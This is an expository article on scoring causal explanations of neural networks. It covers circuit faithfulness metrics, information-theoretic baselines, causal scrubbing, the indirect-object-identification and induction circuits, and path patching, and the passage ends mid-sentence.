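# Information-gain measures for causal explanations of neural networks

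## Circuits, interventions and the information measures used to score them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose the network's architecture and training process, but they don't write the procedure it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of recovering this procedure into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

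To test a circuit, which is a small part of the network thought to produce some behaviour, a researcher overwrites the activity of everything outside it and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The result is usually a percentage, and there are several competing formulas for it, none of them standard. No established measure in this field is called "information gain", but the term fits a family of scores that measure how far an explanation gets from an uninformed baseline towards the full model. The baseline is the result when an explanation claims that nothing in the network matters.

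### The network as a graph

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions in the text by computing weights over the current and earlier positions and taking a weighted mix of the information there. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in many circuit studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

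What makes this architecture convenient to take apart is that the components add. Every position carries a running total, the residual stream, and each head or MLP reads the total so far and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the total after $L$ layers is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

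where $h_0$ is the vector for the input and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$.

A computational graph draws the same calculation as nodes, which compute values, and edges, which carry values from one node to another. A path is a route along the edges from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a two-layer network as their running example. Its layers are $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adds to the running total, and the whole network computes

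$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times on the right, once for each path: straight to the output, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, and through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. A claim that the node $f_0$ matters covers two of those paths. A claim about the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ is narrower, because it concerns only what $f_1$ does with $f_0$'s output, not what $f_0$ contributes directly to the network's output. In a deeper network, even a single edge lies on many paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes tests on whole paths impractical (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

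A circuit is a subset of the nodes, edges or paths in a network's computational graph that, according to the researcher, produces a given behaviour. A node may be a neuron, a head or an entire layer, but none of these is guaranteed to be the right unit. Neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a network's functional parts may not match the parts defined by its architecture.

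"Behaviour" also needs a definition. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it by input-output pairs on a specific dataset, so the dataset is part of what is being explained. An explanation that holds on one set of prompts may fail on another.

### Why researchers intervene

Researchers often study what a component does by training a probe on its activations, the values it takes as the network runs. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these values. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but later parts of the network may not use it.

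In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) demonstrated the gap between the information that probes can decode and the information a model uses. They trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets, where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Probes could recover the nesting depth at each position, but deleting the activation directions that encoded depth barely changed performance. In the harder versions of the task, blocking the attention connection from the closing bracket back to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

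*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causal effect in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, counts were easy to read from the tokens covering the objects, but those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing such tokens flipped the answer, although probes found little count information in them.

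So researchers intervene. An ablation replaces an activation so that it no longer carries information about the reference input, the input on which the behaviour needs explaining. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, put the basic measurement in the language of causal inference. Let $m$ be some measure of the output on input $x$, and let $z$ be a component whose natural value is $z_1$. The indirect effect of $z$ is

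$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter forces $z$ to the value $z_2$ and lets the rest of the network run on from there. The substitute can be zero, an average, or the value the same component takes on another input (the replacement input), and the choice has large effects on the result.

However, an ablation can miss some of the information it is meant to remove. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a property $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe that reads only the first copy. Deleting that copy makes the probe fail but leaves the second copy intact. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative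 accuracy, compared with less than 0.03 for random deletions of the same size. This weakens the bracket-depth result above, because a near-zero drop may mean only that the deletion missed a second copy. It does not weaken the finding about the blocked attention connection, because blocking that connection did cause visible damage.

### Induction and indirect object identification

Much of the work on scoring circuits studies two behaviours. The first is induction, which means predicting "B" after a text of the form "A B … A". In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, GPT-2 continues the single token "N" with common endings such as "athan" or "ancy", but it is much more confident of "athan" when given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N".

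Elhage and colleagues explained the behaviour by a pair of attention heads in different layers. At the position of B, a previous-token head in the earlier layer records that the preceding token was A. At the second A, an induction head in the later layer uses this record to attend to B's position and copies B. One layer is not enough because B and the second A start with no information in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. The explanation is a claim about a path through the two heads, so a list of important heads would leave out how they connect. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presents evidence that induction heads also play a major part in large models' more general ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

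The second behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. They report that one group of heads detects that John occurs twice, a second group uses this to steer attention away from John, and a third, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name. Induction heads are also part of this circuit, but here their output marks where the repeated name first appeared.

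The standard measure on this task is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's gives

$$\text{logit difference} = \ln \frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})},$$

which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Over 100,000 prompts Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, though. About half of the probability went to other tokens, and a measure that compares two names is blind to most of that.

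The same circuit also shows why finding little damage after ablating a part is only weak evidence that the part is unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%, because other heads that had not previously done this job began doing it.

### Measuring in bits

The other common measures come from information theory, and their natural unit is the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

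Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, scores a prediction as $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. Language models are usually trained to minimize this loss.

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and so measures the uncertainty that remains even then:

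$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits.

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the drop in the entropy of $X$ that comes from learning $Y$: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$. If the next name is equally likely to be any of eight, its entropy is 3 bits. An activation that narrows the options to two equally likely names leaves 1 bit, so it carries 2 bits about the name. Elsewhere in machine learning, "information gain" usually means this quantity. In a network, it measures whether information is present, which is what a probe looks for, and not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about information measures in general. They are useful for quantifying what activations encode, but cannot by themselves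 establish a causal mechanism.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. It is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from $P$ with a code built for $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

If the full model gives two names 90% and 10%, and the ablated model gives them 50% each, the KL divergence from full to ablated is 0.53 bits. In the opposite order it is 0.74 bits, so a paper has to state which order it used.

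If outcomes follow $P$, a forecaster who announces $Q$ has an expected log loss of $H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$. In the 90–10 case, a fifty-fifty forecast has an expected loss of 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are unavoidable uncertainty and 0.53 bits are the penalty for announcing fifty-fifty instead of $P$. Papers often use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits. GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of 3.56 nats equals 5.1 bits.

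The measures differ in which changes they detect. Suppose an ablation halves the probability of both "Mary" and "John" and moves the lost probability to unrelated words. The logit difference does not change, but the log loss on "Mary" rises by 1 bit. KL divergence also depends on which words gained the lost probability, which log loss does not. The right measure depends on whether the behaviour under study is choosing between the two names, predicting the next word, or everything the model does on these prompts.

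### Eighty per cent of what?

A claim that a circuit explains 80% of a behaviour needs to specify what the 80% is a share of. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieved 87% of GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, the mean logit difference between the two names was 0.46 (13%) below the full model's 3.56. The 87% is therefore a share of the full model's logit difference, measured from zero, where the two names are equally likely.

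An invented example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Mary and John are the only possible continuations. The full model gives Mary a probability of 0.8, the uninformed baseline gives 0.5, and the circuit on its own gives 2/3.

| Measure, in bits | Baseline | Circuit | Full model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Log loss on "Mary" | 1 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 61% |
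| KL divergence from the full model | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0 | 77% |

Every row scores the same circuit. Of these measures, KL divergence gives it the highest score because, close to the full model, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes most of the divergence. A score based only on whether the circuit and the full model rank the same name first would be 100%.

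All of these measures are in use. *MechRL* (2026) normalises KL divergence much as in the last row, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for a perfect match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the raw KL divergence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model, with a separate count for prompts the model gets wrong, on the reasoning that a circuit that explains the model should reproduce its mistakes. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance", which is another unit. Figures from different papers here cannot be compared without recalculating them.

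Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on how to evaluate claims of this kind, and Barez and colleagues listed the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem in 2026. Agreeing on a formula would solve only part of this problem. Miller and colleagues kept the logit difference and Wang's circuit but varied how they ablated everything outside the circuit. For instance, they ablated edges instead of nodes, or used activations from another prompt instead of averages. The circuit scored above 100% under some variants and below zero under others.

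## Scoring an explanation by its gain over an uninformed baseline

Most circuit scores are versions of a single formula. A researcher chooses a way to measure the distance between two outputs, and computes $D$, the average distance from the full model's output over the inputs that define the behaviour. Then

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{circuit})}{D(\text{baseline})}.$$

The full model scores 100% because its distance from itself is zero, and the uninformed baseline scores 0% by construction. The scores of other explanations depend on how distance is measured and which baseline counts as uninformed.

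Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the formula in this form. Their $D(\text{circuit})$ is the average unexplained effect, which is how far the output moves when only the circuit runs on the reference input and everything else runs on a replacement input. Their $D(\text{baseline})$ is how far the output moves when the whole network runs on the replacement input. The distance can be KL divergence or the absolute difference between two numbers, such as losses.

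"Loss recovered" comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as interchangeable, then checks how well the network still performs. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the score as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{circuit}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $L$ is an average loss. For $L_{\text{random}}$ the researchers shuffle the labels, so that each of the model's outputs meets the label of some other input. This is the general formula again, with $L - L_{\text{model}}$ in the place of $D$.

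Normalised faithfulness, the version in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, starts from a measure of success $m$, such as the average logit difference:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, in which the researcher ablates every component under test. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their IOI circuit is the same fraction with $m(\varnothing)$ set to zero. All of these formulas average over prompts before dividing, and dividing first can give a very different number.

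### Below 0% and above 100%

The score falls below zero when the circuit's output is further from the full model's than the baseline's is, and it has no lower limit. This can easily happen when a circuit is confidently wrong. For example, the earlier model gives two names 90% and 10%, and a fifty-fifty baseline is 0.53 bits away. A circuit that gives them 10% and 90% is 2.54 bits away, so its share explained is about −378%. Networks often contain components that push against the right answer, and a circuit that keeps those but omits the components that normally outweigh them will favor the wrong answer.

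A score based on a true distance can't exceed 100%, because distances are never negative. Loss recovered and normalised faithfulness use signed differences, so they exceed 100% when the circuit has a lower loss or a larger logit difference than the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports an IOI circuit with $F = 1.486$. Its average logit difference overshoots the full model's by about half the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, so it describes the full model no more accurately than a circuit that scores 51%. Some researchers therefore average $|1 - F|$, which treats overshoot and shortfall alike. Ranking circuits from highest to lowest $F$ favours those that do the task better than the model they are supposed to explain.

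The *Causal scrubbing* appendix calls loss recovered "not very meaningful as a fraction" and more of an aid for comparing losses, though it adds that explanations scoring closer to 100% do make predictions more consistent with the model.

### The gain in bits

When the distance is KL divergence, the gain over the baseline has a more direct meaning than the percentage. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the full model's output distribution, $c$ the circuit's and $b$ the baseline's. The gain is the amount by which the circuit reduces the divergence:

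$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,b) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,c) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{b(x)} - \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{c(x)} = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log_2\frac{c(x)}{b(x)}\right].$$

The $p(x)$ inside the logarithms cancels, so the gain compares how well the circuit and the baseline predict the full model's output. For each token drawn from the full model's distribution, take the ratio of the circuit's probability to the baseline's. The gain is the average base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds one bit to that token's contribution.

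In the earlier example with two names, the full model gave Mary a probability of 0.8, the circuit gave 2/3 and the baseline gave 1/2. On the 80% of draws that come out as Mary, the circuit's log-probability is $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits higher than the baseline's. On the 20% that come out as John, it is 0.585 bits lower. The average gain is 0.215 bits, which is 77% of the baseline's KL divergence of 0.278 bits from the full model and matches the share in the KL row of the earlier table. The gain in bits is worth reporting beside the percentage, since 77% of a quarter of a bit is a much smaller gain than 77% of five bits.

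The same reading works for log loss, with correct labels taking the place of draws from the full model. Let $X$ be the input and $Y$ its label, and let the baseline be the label frequencies $P(Y)$, which is the best forecast anyone can make without looking at the input. The circuit's gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{c(Y\mid X)}{P(Y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{P(Y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{c(Y\mid X)}\right].$$

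The first term on the right is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$. The other is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities of the labels given the input and the circuit's probabilities, so it can't be negative. It follows that

$$L_{\text{frequencies}} - L_{\text{circuit}} \;\le\; I(X;Y),$$

and the two sides are equal only when the circuit gives every label its true probability on every input. The inequality still holds if the components outside the circuit run on replacement inputs, provided that the researcher draws those inputs without regard to the label.

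This is the closest these scores come to "information gain" in its usual sense, but the gain is not the amount of information in the circuit's output. If the input fully determines which of two equally common labels is correct, $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit. A circuit that always favours the right label, but only with a probability of 0.55, has a loss of 0.86 bits and a gain of 0.14 bits, even though its output always identifies the label. The gain is low because the circuit is badly calibrated, but the score alone does not distinguish this circuit from one that has lost most of the information.

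### The same circuit at 85% and 51%

That ceiling applies only when the baseline is the label frequencies. Shuffled labels are a much worse forecast, and they get worse as the model becomes more confident.

Suppose that the two labels are equally common and the model always gives the right one a probability of 0.99. Its loss is $-\log_2 0.99$, about 0.014 bits. After shuffling, half of its outputs are still paired with a matching label and have a loss of 0.014 bits each. The other half are paired with the wrong label and have a loss of $-\log_2 0.01 = 6.64$ bits each, so the average loss is 3.33 bits. A calibrated guess, which here gives each label a probability of 0.5, has a loss of 1 bit. Now suppose that a circuit has a loss of 0.5 bits.

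| Baseline | Loss of the baseline | Share for the circuit | Share for a constant fifty-fifty forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 3.33 bits | 85% | 70% |
| Calibrated guess | 1 bit | 51% | 0% |

The last column is the main concern. When the zero point is shuffled labels, a forecast that ignores the input recovers 70% of the loss. If the model gave the right label a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.99, the constant forecast would recover 85% and the circuit 92%, although neither had changed. Measured from shuffled labels, the model's own gain is 3.31 bits, on a label that carries only 1 bit. The surplus is the penalty for confident predictions scored against shuffled labels, and a circuit can avoid most of it just by being less confident.

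Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues likewise warn that even a poor hypothesis will recover close to 100% of the loss when the network is usually right and very confident. They suggest that a better denominator would be the loss of a uniform forecast, or of one that matches the class frequencies.

There is a real argument for using shuffled labels as the baseline, though. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix concedes that shuffled labels give a higher loss than a calibrated guess, but defends them because the aim is to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea would have to propose that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs. Resampling ablation tests that proposal by replacing each output with the model's output on a random input. These outputs are just as confident as before and half of them are wrong, so the loss is exactly 3.33 bits. This procedure does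 not produce the calibrated guess when the explanation is empty. If the calibrated guess were the zero point, the empty explanation would score −236%.

Shuffled labels are therefore the right zero point for scoring the procedure, but they don't reliably show whether the circuit predicts the label better than a constant would. A paper can support both comparisons by reporting the raw losses (here 3.33, 1, 0.5 and 0.014 bits), so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they need.

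Some baselines are narrower and disrupt only the components being explained. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* starts by replacing only the outputs of a two-layer model's induction heads with their outputs on random other sequences. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same kind of baseline for their induction experiments. In their two-layer model, running every path through two induction heads on a random text changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. On this scale, 0% means that an explanation is no better than one in which the induction heads do nothing. This is a sensible zero for a claim about induction heads, but the score measures a share of their effect on the loss, not of the model's overall performance. The same unexplained effect would almost certainly be a smaller share of the gap between the model and an empty network, because that gap includes everything else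 the model has learned about text.

Even with a well-chosen zero, a single percentage is hard to judge. *Interpretability As A Science* argues that we also need the distribution of scores that other explanations would get. Its proposal, borrowed from permutation tests in statistics, is to compute the same measure for many rival explanations and see how far into the tail the favoured one falls. The rivals have to suit the question. Comparing a path with other paths through the network tests whether it matters more than they do. Comparing the function that a component supposedly computes with other functions is a different test, and a hypothesis could pass one and fail the other.

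A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing also came to doubt the percentages. In a comment under Redwood Research's post, written a few months after the work, the researcher called it a "substantial mistake" to have believed that they knew what "loss explained" means. The experiments had produced scores like 20% and 50%, and the researcher could not tell whether such explanations were basically wrong or mostly right but missing some minor factors. A score of 95% would have been easier to accept as basically correct. The researcher suggested using the score to find explanations, but judging them by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In a later review, one of the method's developers still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin".

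### Average loss or the whole output

Researchers disagree more sharply about how to measure the distance between the circuit and the full model. One option is to compare the circuit's average loss with the full model's average loss. The other is to compare their outputs on each prompt, for instance by KL divergence, and then average the results.

KL divergence from the full model is the extra log loss when the full model supplies the labels, so choosing between it and log loss on the dataset means choosing whether the labels come from the model or the dataset. With the model's labels, any departure from the model's output on a prompt adds to the loss, and no other prompt can offset it, whereas with the dataset's labels a departure can raise the loss on one prompt and lower it on another.

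The main argument for average loss, given in the *Causal scrubbing* appendix, is that an explanation matching the whole distribution of outputs would also have to account for whatever is random in the model. A network with random, untrained weights does nothing of interest, but an explanation of its exact outputs would have to be enormous.

The appendix also has a more realistic case, a toy model that represents two independent variables with one neuron. The variables interfere, so each one affects the model's estimate of the other. A reasonable explanation is that the model represents both variables and the interference only adds error. To test this, the researcher draws the interference term from other, random examples. The average loss stays roughly the same, but the errors fall on different examples. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would penalize the explanation on almost every input. The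 appendix counts it as a success because the matching loss is evidence that the model isn't using the interference in a more sophisticated way.

In the discussion under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one commenter defends average loss for cases where we want to know why a model does well on a validation set so that we can predict whether it will also do well on new data. An explanation that gets the mechanism right but the interference wrong would still be useful for this, even though its KL divergence would be poor.

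Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also note that with log loss, any path that only moves probability among the wrong labels drops out of the explanation, and they hope this makes the explanation smaller. They give an example in which averaging is useful because effects cancel. Suppose the prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, and the researcher wants to find the parts of the model that store facts about animals. The measurements will also pick up parts that store how common each animal's name is. Adding mirrored prompts that ask which animal is smaller cancels those contributions in the average loss, and swapping the order of the animals cancels any preference for the more recent name.

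Cancellation also hides mistakes. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) constructs wrong explanations that recover the full loss because they help on some inputs and hurt on others, and recommends looking at the loss on individual examples.

A reader of the *Causal scrubbing* appendix put the objection in its purest form. Train a network on the sine function until it fits well, then evaluate it on data where every target happens to be zero. Over whole periods, the mean squared error of $\sin x$ against zero is 1/2. The mean squared error of $\cos x$ is also 1/2. A circuit that computes the cosine therefore matches the model's loss perfectly, even though it computes a different function. The average squared distance between the two outputs is

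$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sin x - \cos x)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \sin 2x\big] = 1,$$

which is also the average squared distance between $\sin x$ and the sine of an unrelated input. Judged by its outputs, the circuit explains 0%.

The reply in that discussion was that the metric determines the question. Using squared error against those targets means asking why the model does as well, or as badly, as it does, and for that question a cosine is as good as a sine. Someone who wants to know why the model computes a sine should measure the distance from a sine. The formula for loss recovered supports this reply indirectly. Shuffling labels that are all zero changes nothing, so $L_{\text{random}}$ equals $L_{\text{model}}$ and the denominator is zero. The model's loss on this data doesn't depend on matching inputs to labels, so there is no gain for a circuit to recover.

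The reader was not satisfied, because with a large network nobody knows beforehand that it computes a sine. The model's outputs are always available, however, so why not ask for both a matching loss and matching outputs? The answer was that this would accept fewer false explanations but would not solve the problem. Imagine a model that computes

$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin x - \sin x$$

with three separate components. A circuit with just one of them reproduces every output exactly and omits two working parts that happen to cancel.

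That answer is correct, but it is a reason to distrust any comparison of outputs, not a reason to prefer average loss. The case for average loss therefore depends on the noise argument, which makes the empirical assumption that the differences that disappear in the average are noise. A path that makes no net difference on the test data could be a leftover with no function, but it could also be, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note, a heuristic that helps on a wider range of inputs and is neutral on these. Anyone predicting the model's behavior on new data would need to know about such a heuristic.

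One compromise is to compare losses on each example before averaging, which stops differences on separate prompts from cancelling. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested using absolute differences, and *Interpretability As A Science* recommends squared differences for the same reason. The commenter also mentioned that the appendix's section on the choice of metric was controversial even among its authors. If the model's loss is 1 bit on each of two prompts and the circuit's losses are 0 and 2 bits, the average losses are equal, but the average absolute difference is 1 bit. These measures still ignore changes among the wrong labels. They also reintroduce the noise, so the toy model with interference would score badly.

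### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

If the differences that averages hide were mostly noise, a circuit with a good score would not fail systematically on any kind of prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026) tests this on prompts that the model gets wrong, which averages tend to hide.

The largest experiment tests GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Among 100,000 test prompts, the model preferred the wrong name on 884. The researchers kept all 884 errors and a sample of 10,000 correct answers, weighted to reflect the full set, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. They tested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes edges that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep.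 The results below are for mean ablation, which replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations.

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 95.6% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 116.7% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
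| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 148.6% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2 small's errors must have given the right answer. A coin toss would reproduce half of the errors. The circuit found by hand is meant to explain the model, but it reproduces only 15% of the errors and answers correctly on the other 85% of those prompts. Normalised faithfulness doesn't reveal this. Neither would a plain count of agreements, because the model errs on fewer than 1% of prompts and the circuit agrees with it about 98.8% of the time overall.

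These results don't show that KL divergence is a better measure than average loss. All three automated methods searched for circuits by minimising the KL divergence from the full model's output, on wrong answers as well as right ones, and still missed most of the errors. KL divergence stops one prompt from offsetting another, but a large majority can still dominate the average, and only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for the search were errors. When the researchers gave errors half of the total weight in a follow-up with ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

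The rarity of wrong answers does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than correct ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B model was wrong on 38% of the examples used for the search. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Errors may also be close calls that any small disturbance would flip. The researchers tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer on which the model's preference was about equally strong. This removed much of the gap in several of the ARC settings. With 2% of the edges, a circuit for Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all correct choices on ARC-Challenge, but only 46.7% of the matched correct choices and 54.9% of the errors. The gap remained in IOI, where the circuit found by hand reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct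 answers and 14.8% of the matched errors.

A circuit with a higher faithfulness score can be worse at reproducing the model's errors. On a second task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. A circuit found by hand had a normalised faithfulness of 101.7% and reproduced 35.8% of errors, while an EAP-IG circuit had a faithfulness of 65.1% and reproduced 69.4% of errors. The EAP-IG circuit did worse on correct answers, at 65.6% against 77.1%, so which circuit explains the model better depends on what the explanation is for.

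The study's strongest evidence on the argument about noise comes from an attempt to repair the IOI circuit. Starting from the 26 heads, the researchers searched for omitted heads, each at a specific position in the text, that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors when restored. They chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, by an amount that lost about as many correct answers, raised it to 20%.

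The researchers then found that the object in the sentence was one cause of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had gained. They fed the added heads information from a version of the prompt in which the object was "snack", so that "gave a bone to" became "gave a snack to", and ran the rest of the computation on the original text. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The usual account of the IOI circuit concerns which name appears twice and gives the object no role.

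For this task at least, much of what averaging would discard is systematic and can be traced to particular heads. The evidence comes from a single circuit and a few hundred errors. The original circuit has 26 heads at fixed positions, and it took 63 more to recover three quarters of the errors on fewer than 1% of the prompts. A researcher who wants a small circuit has a reason to leave out the extra heads, but should then say that the circuit explains only how the model gets the answer right.

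## Path patching: testing which routes through the network matter

Every score above requires the output of the circuit alone, but the circuit can only run as part of the whole network, so the researcher has to choose what the rest of the network computes. When the claim is about whole components, overwriting the components outside the circuit is enough. Path patching handles narrower claims, in which a component matters to one later component but not to another. The researcher runs the network on two inputs at once, sending the reference input along the routes that supposedly matter and a replacement input along all the others.

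### From one head to another

An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that position's value goes into the head's output. An earlier component can therefore influence this output through the head's queries, keys or values.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these routes apart in the IOI circuit. Ablating a head in the ordinary way disturbs everything downstream, so it doesn't separate a head that writes the answer from one that steers the heads that do. Their procedure takes one sender head and a set of receivers, such as the queries of some later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. It needs four runs:

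1. Run the model on the replacement prompt (the same sentence with three unrelated names) and store the activations.
2. Do the same for the reference prompt.
3. Run the reference prompt again, with the sender set to its activation from the replacement prompt and every other head frozen at its activation from the reference prompt. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the receivers.
4. Run the reference prompt once more, with the receivers set to the recorded values and everything after them computed normally.

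Since the third run freezes the other heads, the sender can affect the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The route's importance is measured by how much the logit difference changes in the last run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Patching the route from each head to the logits identified three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10, and two late heads that lower the right name's logit. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 control the name movers' queries. The values of these four heads depend on two heads that attend from the second "John" back to the first, and on two induction heads that attend to the word after the first "John". The induction heads' keys depend mainly on two previous-token heads, in layers 2 and 4. Together, these heads form a chain of four links from the names in the prompt to the prediction.

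Researchers found this circuit with path patching, but they got its 87% score by ablating all the heads outside it. Path patching tests one link at a time, so scoring a claim about many complete routes requires a way to run all of them together.

### Giving every path its own copy of the input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supplied that in 2023. Their two-layer example computes $G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$, with one appearance of $x$ for each path. They rewrite the network so that each appearance can take a different value:

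$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

This is the treeified graph. To build it, whenever more than one later node uses a result, we give each of those nodes its own copy of the calculation that produces it. Here both $f_1$ and the output use the sum $f_0(x) + x$, so the graph needs two copies of the sum. Each copy uses $x$ twice, so the treeified graph has four inputs. It also has two copies of $f_0$, with the same weights. If all four inputs equal $x$, the output is the same as in the original graph, so $G_T(x, x, x, x) = G(x)$.

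A hypothesis is a set $P$ of paths that supposedly matter. To test it, the researcher draws a reference input $x_r$ and a replacement input $x_c$ and sets

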